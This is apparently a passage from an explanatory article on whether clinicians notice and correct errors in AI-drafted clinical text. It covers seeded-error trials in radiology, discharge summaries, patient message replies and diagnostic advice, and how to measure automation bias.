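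Edit counts are hard to interpret because clinicians also edit for style, and an unedited note may be one that they checked and found correct. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of UK general practitioners, 41% of those using AI documentation said they corrected nearly all of it, while 16% said they corrected a tenth or less. Those who corrected little may be careless or may tolerate clumsy wording. Clinicians surveyed for *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* said they verified about 70% of AI-drafted text on average. The survey could not show whether they skipped the rest because it was low-risk or because they trusted the software too much.

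Edits are more informative when researchers know the text is wrong. One of the emergency department drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed this error from their notes. The least experienced physician left it in, but the final note doesn't show whether they overlooked it.

Researchers can also ask clinicians afterwards what they remember. The questions should cover facts on which the summary and record differ. A doctor who remembers that the X-ray showed "possible" pneumonia must have seen the report or doubted the summary, but could remember the warfarin from either source. Forgetting a fact is weaker evidence that the clinician never noticed it. AHRQ, a US government agency for healthcare quality, describes the generation effect, in which people retain information better when they produce it themselves than when they read it.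 Clinicians might therefore remember less from an AI summary than from writing their own, even if they noticed just as much at the time.

The treatment plan matters most to the patient, but it is the least specific measure of whether the doctor noticed an error in the AI summary. Many errors would not change any sensible plan, and a doctor who always orders a repeat X-ray for smokers can get the plan right without noticing the error.

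### A trial with seeded errors

Researchers can combine these measures in a trial with seeded errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes an earlier trial of diagnostic advice that randomly assigned 44 physicians to ChatGPT suggestions with or without deliberate errors. Physicians could choose whether to consult the suggestions, and only about 70% of each group did. Without that figure, one might assume that everyone in the error group had seen the errors.

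For an AI summary, suppose that each text ends with a draft plan that would be right if the summary were right. In one case, the record describes a life-threatening reaction to penicillin, the summary calls it an upset stomach, and the draft plan is to give amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. Twenty clinicians each read ten flawed summaries, which makes 200 readings:

| | Readings | Share of the row above |
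|---|---|---|
| Summary contains a seeded error | 200 | |
| Clinician opens the source | 120 | 0.60 |
| Clinician flags the error | 90 | 0.75 |
| Clinician changes the plan | 70 | 0.78 |

The overall success rate is 0.60 × 0.75 × 0.78 = 0.35, or 35%. Of the 130 failures, 80 occurred because the clinician did not open the source, 30 because the clinician opened it but did not flag the error, and 20 because the clinician flagged the error but did not change the plan. If clinicians always opened the source and the other rates stayed the same, the success rate would rise to 58%. If they instead flagged every error after opening the source, it would rise to 47%, and if they changed the plan after every flag, it would rise to 45%.

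The other rates might change. Clinicians may open the source because they are already suspicious, so those who did not open it might have flagged fewer than 75% of the errors if they had. Researchers could test this by displaying the relevant passage beside the summary in a random half of the readings, much as a location mark shows a radiologist where to look. If clinicians flagged only 55% of the errors in those readings, suspicion would probably explain part of the 75% rate.

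Clinicians can also flag an error without opening the source, for instance because the sentence contradicts another one. If ten of the 90 flags had been made this way, the rate after opening the source would be 80 out of 120, or 0.67.

The trial also needs controls without errors. Suppose that the clinicians read another 200 summaries of comparable cases, with correct text and a suitable draft plan:

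| | With a seeded error | Without an error |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged the sentence | 90 | 10 |
| Changed the plan after a flag | 70 | 2 |
| Changed the plan without a flag | 18 | 12 |

There were only ten false flags, so clinicians were not simply flagging everything. The three stage rates leave out the changes in the bottom row, where clinicians changed the plan in 18 of the 110 unflagged readings with an error (16%) and in 12 of the 190 without one (6%). At the 6% control rate, about seven of the 18 changes would have happened anyway. The other 11 may have come from clinicians who noticed the error but didn't flag it, or who read about the allergy in the record without comparing it with the summary.

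Clinicians also overlook facts when they read a record without AI, so a third group should work from the record alone. Suppose that 60% of this group chose a suitable plan. If all 88 changes in the error group were improvements, 44% of that group ended with a suitable plan. In that case, the flawed summaries lowered the share of suitable plans by 16 percentage points. Another 40% of readings would probably have ended with an unsuitable plan even without AI.

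Omissions are harder to seed than false statements. Fox and colleagues found that 32% of the facts in their notes appeared in more than one place. When they tried to remove a fact completely, their AI checkers accepted only 71 of 126 attempts. Most of the others failed because the fact survived elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Researchers also need to agree beforehand which omissions matter. Two AI models that graded the importance of facts agreed barely better than chance (kappa 0.18). Agreement was much higher with written criteria (0.66), but that comparison used different models and facts. The disagreement between the two clinicians in Lin and colleagues' study suggests that human graders need written criteria too.

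If half of the summaries in a trial contained a dangerous error, clinicians would also learn to check more than they normally do. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, reviewers found omissions in 18% of 356 notes and hallucinations in 11.5%, but potentially serious omissions in only 2% and potentially serious hallucinations in only 2.5%. If researchers put errors in 5% of summaries, they would need 4,000 readings to get 200 of a summary with an error.

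## What trials of AI-written clinical text have measured

Researchers who have seeded errors in AI-written clinical text have used rates well above 5%. In four trials, between a fifth and a half of the texts or cases contained an error. Most trials have recorded only the report a radiologist signed, the message a doctor sent or the diagnosis a doctor gave. These records don't show whether the clinician missed a remaining error or noticed it and left it in.

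### Radiology reports drafted by AI

When AI drafts a radiology report, the radiologist has to check text, but the evidence is still an image on the screen.

Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, tested such drafts with one radiologist and two residents (doctors training in the specialty), who each reported on 20 chest CT scans. The readers started from a draft for half of the scans and from a standard template describing a normal chest for the other half. The drafts only simulated an AI product. GPT-4 inserted the findings from each scan's original report into the template and, for half of the scans, introduced one to three errors, such as an invented or missing finding.

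Median reporting time fell from 573 seconds with templates to 435 with drafts. An independent radiologist found about eight clinically significant errors in the 30 signed reports written with drafts and 11 in the 29 written with templates, an average of 0.27 and 0.38 per report. Acosta and colleagues suggest that drafts may save time without compromising accuracy, even when some of them contain errors. But with so few errors, the true error rate with drafts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.7 times the rate with templates. Also, only about 15 of the 30 reports began with a flawed draft.

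The study also doesn't show what happened to the seeded errors. The readers encountered somewhere between 15 and 45 of them. The eight errors in the signed reports could be seeded errors that remained, findings the readers missed themselves, or mistakes they added. Comparing each flawed draft with its signed report would show how many seeded errors remained, but not whether the reader had noticed them.

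The reporting software highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, whether or not it was correct. An invented nodule would stand out, but if the draft missed a real nodule, the reader would see only the template's usual wording for a normal lung. Readers who started from the plain template saw the same wording and had to find the nodule themselves. If readers with drafts missed more of these nodules, the most likely reason would be that they searched the scan less carefully because they assumed the AI had already checked it. This study was too small for that comparison, but a larger one could use it to isolate the search stage.

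*Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025) tracked the eye movements of eight medical students and residents as they reported on 35 chest X-rays from intensive care. The readers typed free text in the first session, filled in a form in the second, and in the third corrected a form that AI had filled in. The AI was an image classifier that graded the severity of findings such as fluid around the lungs, not a language model.

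| Average | Free text | Empty form | Form filled in by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts (kappa) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Reporting time per X-ray | 88 s | 37 s | 25 s |
| Time looking at the X-ray, novices | 28.4 s | 16.5 s | 8.8 s |
| Time looking at the X-ray, more experienced readers | 8.1 s | 6.1 s | 6.5 s |

The novices looked at the X-ray for about half as long when AI had filled in the form as when the form was empty. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and by the third session the readers had already seen the same X-rays twice. A shorter look would be worrying on X-rays that the AI had graded wrongly.

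The AI's answers agreed with the experts better (0.81) than the readers' corrected forms did (0.71). The readers would have scored higher by leaving every form unchanged, so they did not simply accept the AI's answers. The researchers had described the AI as a work in progress, and six of the eight readers reported low trust in it. A changed grade shows that the reader disagreed with the AI, but a reader may have left a grade unchanged because they checked it and agreed, skipped it, or doubted it but weren't sure enough to change it.

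Gaze data could have helped separate these possibilities if the researchers had been able to match it to individual findings. But many of the X-rays showed several findings, and nobody had outlined them. Khoobi and colleagues write that an analysis of search and recognition errors would need X-rays with a single, precisely outlined finding.

In routine care, researchers usually don't know which drafts contain errors or where the radiologist looked. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) studied a 12-hospital system that had built its own AI model to draft X-ray reports. They compared 11,980 reports that radiologists wrote from these drafts with 11,980 earlier reports written without them. Average documentation time fell from 189 to 160 seconds. Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had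 started as AI drafts, and their ratings showed no difference in clinical accuracy.

Huang and colleagues measured editing by the word error rate, which is the number of words substituted, added or deleted, divided by the number of words in the draft. The median was 0.31 for chest X-rays and 0.63 for other X-rays. A radiologist could reach 0.31 by rephrasing correct sentences. Deleting "no" from "no pneumothorax" (no collapsed lung) in a 50-word draft reverses the diagnosis but gives a rate of 0.02. The reviewers rated only the final reports, so a low rating would not show whether a mistake came from the draft or the radiologist.

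Reading speed and acceptance rates are also ambiguous measures. Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports* describes a study in which five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays, and reading time fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds with AI-written reports. In a similar study by Hong and colleagues, five radiologists approved a growing share of AI reports without revision as the study went on, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. Hong and colleagues interpret this as growing confidence, which may have been justified, but the radiologists may instead have been checking less. Seeding errors evenly through such a study would help distinguish these explanations. Readers who came to approve more of the correct reports but no more of the flawed ones would have become better at recognising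 good reports, while those who came to approve more of both would probably be checking less.

### Summaries of a hospital stay

The hospital course is the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during a patient's stay. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization*, ten residents at NYU Langone edited pairs of these summaries, one by a physician and one by a language model built into the hospital's record system, without knowing which was which. They spent ten minutes reading a patient's record and then had three minutes for editing. Eight hospitalists, doctors who specialise in caring for hospital patients, then rated the results.

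Becker's Hospital Review reports that the residents edited a smaller share of the AI summaries but the hospitalists flagged more inaccuracies in them, which raised concerns about automation bias. Another possible explanation is that the AI drafts had more errors to begin with. Suppose the AI drafts had 40 errors and the physicians' drafts had 20, and the residents removed a quarter of the errors from each. The hospitalists would find 30 errors in the AI summaries and 15 in the physicians', even though the residents had been equally vigilant with both. The residents may also have edited the AI summaries less because the prose needed less polishing. To measure vigilance, researchers would have to count the errors in each draft before editing and check which ones the residents removed.

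The residents did not know which summaries came from AI, so they could not have knowingly deferred to it unless they recognised its style. They may still have been less suspicious of fluent text. Sánchez says that fluent, assured language could plausibly make automation bias more likely, but that the studies in his review had not tested this directly. Researchers could test it by putting the same false statement into a polished and a clumsy version of one summary.

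Even a count of the remaining errors would not show whether the residents had noticed them. With only three minutes, a resident might notice a minor inaccuracy but leave it in order to fix something more important.

Stanford's pilot of MedAgentBrief, a summarising tool, recorded some of the problems physicians noticed in its drafts. TechTarget reports that the tool ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and emailed the physician a new draft every night. According to *MedAgentBrief*, a conference abstract, it produced 384 summaries for 11 hospitalists over ten weeks in 2025, and the hospitalists used 219 (57%), with edits, in the final discharge summary. They returned feedback forms for 100 drafts, reporting omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%.

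These percentages count only the errors that physicians noticed and reported, not all the errors the model made. Hallucinations may have been rare or hard to spot. The forms covered 88 of the 219 drafts that physicians used (40%) but only 12 of the 165 they did not (7%). If physicians tended to discard the worst drafts, the feedback overstates the quality of the tool's drafts.

Omissions were the most commonly reported problem, even though a missing fact should be harder to notice than a false one. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, many omissions concerned events after the overnight draft or laboratory results stored outside the clinical notes. A physician who treated the patient that day would know about such events without checking the record, which may explain why omissions were reported so often. A clinician who had never met the patient might report fewer omissions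 from the same summaries.

One omission shows how clinicians can disagree about an error after noticing it. The draft said that a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It did not mention that the patient had already completed a nine-day course, or that the oral antibiotics were a preventive treatment for something else. A physician rated the summary as likely to cause moderate harm, but independent reviewers concluded that it posed no risk, according to Stanford (2026). Physicians saw a potential for mild harm in another 21 summaries and none in 88. (These ratings add up to 110, although the feedback covered 100 summaries.)

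The researchers could match each feedback form to the final discharge summary to find cases where a physician noticed and reported an omission but did not add the missing fact. The published figures do not include that comparison. To find errors that nobody reported, someone would have to check the drafts against the patients' records.

The pilot also gives a reason for caution about surveys in which clinicians estimate how much AI text they check. The physicians thought the tool saved them more than ten minutes per discharge summary, but the measured savings in median documentation time were at most 2.9 minutes and not statistically significant.

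### Replies to patients and consultation notes

Doctors in some health systems answer patients' online messages by editing a draft written by AI. This is similar to checking a summary, since the doctor has to compare the text with what is known about the patient, but the draft is short and, once edited, goes directly to the patient.

Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians failed to correct an average of 66.6% of the flawed drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Depending on the draft, between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent it without changing a word, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical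 errors* (2025). Twenty physicians and four flawed drafts make 80 readings, so these percentages imply approximately the following:

| What the physician did with a flawed draft | Readings |
|---|---|
| Corrected the error | 27 |
| Edited the draft, but did not adequately correct the error | 21 |
| Sent the draft unedited | 32 |

The middle row shows that editing a draft is weak evidence that the physician noticed the error. In about 21 readings, the physician edited the draft but left the error in or corrected only part of it. A partial correction would mean that the physician had noticed something, but a change of tone would not. The 32 unedited drafts probably include many errors that the physicians missed, since a physician who spotted a dangerous statement would have little reason to send it. But some physicians may have noticed the error and judged it too small to matter, and they were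 not asked about this in the simulation.

The 14 drafts without seeded errors could serve as a control. Physicians edited about 60% of the flawed drafts in some way. If they also edited about 60% of the correct ones, the errors had no visible effect on whether they edited. The simulation had no group of physicians writing replies without AI, so it cannot show how many similar mistakes physicians would have made on their own.

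After the task, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. This suggests that most of the physicians who sent drafts with errors did not know they had done so, which is weak evidence that they overlooked the errors. However, they may have been rating the drafts as a whole, and most of the drafts were fine.

Doctors seem to edit AI drafts more in live use. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. In the real-world pilots among them, doctors used few of the drafts and needed to edit nearly all of those before sending. The studies commonly measured how much doctors edited and how long the messages were, neither of which shows whether a doctor caught an error.

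Most of the evidence on how clinicians check notes that software writes from recorded consultations comes from their own estimates in surveys. Records of which notes clinicians signed without edits would be more objective but would reveal little about whether they had read them. If 2.5% of notes contain a potentially serious hallucination, as in the review mentioned earlier, a careful clinician might correct only two or three notes in 100 and sign the rest unedited. The records would look much the same if the clinician had signed all 100 unread.

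A planned trial will test AI-written drafts of the handoff notes that hospital doctors write for the colleague taking over. According to Syfrah, a site that lists clinical trials, the study aims to recruit 90 participants and will randomly give some of them the drafts, with instructions to review each one and edit it where necessary. The trial will measure writing time and exhaustion, but its listed measures do not include errors that the doctors catch or miss.

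### Wrong diagnostic advice

A doctor who asks a chatbot for diagnostic advice gives their own answer instead of approving the AI's text. Trials of such advice measure whether wrong text changes the doctor's decision, but not whether the doctor corrects the text.

The ChatGPT trial described in NEJM Clinician took place in Pakistan. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the 44 participating physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into the optional ChatGPT-4o suggestions for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the proposed next steps.

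| | Correct advice in all six cases | Wrong advice in three of the six |
|---|---|---|
| Average reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

The adjusted difference in reasoning scores was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The scores appear to average all six cases, so if the whole difference came from the three cases with wrong advice, the drop in those cases was about 28 points. And if the errors affected only the roughly 70% of physicians who consulted ChatGPT, the drop among them was about 40 points.

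The comparison group received correct advice on the same three cases, so part of the gap between the groups reflects the benefit of correct advice rather than harm from wrong advice. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes a method that "precisely quantifies automation bias", but doing so would require a third group working without AI, like the students who received no alerts in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues.

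The total score also cannot show whether a physician noticed that the advice conflicted with the case, but parts of the scoring scheme might. Suppose ChatGPT suggests a heart attack, and a physician writes down a normal blood test as evidence against it but still lists a heart attack first. This physician noticed the contrary evidence but gave it too little weight, while one who never mentions the blood test may have overlooked it. Researchers could look for both patterns by reporting the evidence scores and leading diagnoses separately for the three flawed cases.

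In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a way to reduce the harm from wrong advice. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained deliberate errors in three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic light and a numerical rating for the advice on each case. The rating was the average of the outputs of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

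The physicians may have improved without examining the advice more carefully. A physician who sees a red light can infer that the advice is probably wrong and ignore it without finding the error. Patients might benefit, but the physician would be relying on one AI output to decide whether to rely on another. Researchers could test whether physicians check the advice by showing a green light beside some of the flawed advice. Physicians who checked it would still catch errors, while those who followed the light would miss more than physicians who saw no light. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so it cannot show whether either would have worked alone.

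### Error rates of the drafts

Many studies of AI-written text evaluate the drafts, not the clinicians who use them. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, 22 physicians rated AI and human summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing who had written them. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, in which software compared AI replies with real ones. Such results go out of date as developers replace their models, and they do not show how many errors a clinician would catch.

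These trials provide a useful baseline, because reviewers also object to text written by people. In a large study of chest X-rays cited in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewers accepted 70.5% of AI-written reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. Radiologists who revise a quarter of the AI drafts they receive may be revising no more than they would if a colleague had written the reports.

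The number of errors that reach the final text depends on both the model and the reader:

Errors remaining = errors in the drafts × share that clinicians fail to correct

Suppose 100 drafts contain 20 errors and clinicians fail to correct half of them, leaving ten. If a better model makes only ten errors, but clinicians trust it more and fail to correct 80% of them, eight remain. Halving the model's errors would then reduce the remaining errors by only a fifth. Researchers could measure this effect by giving groups of clinicians different proportions of flawed drafts and comparing how often each group corrects the same errors.

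### Recording what clinicians noticed and what they did

No published trial appears to have recorded, during ordinary work, both whether clinicians noticed each seeded error in an AI-written text and what they did about it. The study by Bedi and colleagues comes close because clinicians highlighted missing facts and edited the summary as separate tasks, but the researchers had asked them to look for omissions.

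*RadMatch* (2026), a benchmark for evaluating radiology reports, has detailed data on both detection and judgment. Two of four radiologists searched each report for errors without knowing how many the researchers had seeded. They logged every error they found and judged whether it was clinically significant.

| Seeded errors in the report | Errors logged per reading |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 |
| 1–2 | 1.3 |
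| 3–4 | 2.7 |
| 5–7 | 4.2 |

The radiologists logged almost no errors in reports without seeded errors, so most of the errors they logged in the other reports were probably seeded. If the average number of seeded errors per report in each row was the midpoint of that row's range, the radiologists found about 87% of the errors in reports with one or two and 70% in reports with five to seven. Their only task was to find errors, so radiologists using a draft to write a report would probably find fewer.

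The researchers intended every seeded error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists rated only 29% of the errors they logged that way. They considered 71% of the hallucinations insignificant, since an invented finding is often benign. Some radiologists who notice a harmless hallucination in a draft might therefore leave it there, and a study that counted only the errors that remained could not distinguish them from radiologists who had overlooked it.

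The radiologists did not have to correct or sign these reports, so it is unknown how many of the insignificant errors they would have left in. Researchers could find out by having radiologists edit and sign drafts with seeded errors, then asking about each error that remained. As with missed cancers, some radiologists would claim to have noticed errors they saw only when asked, so the questions should also cover correct sentences.
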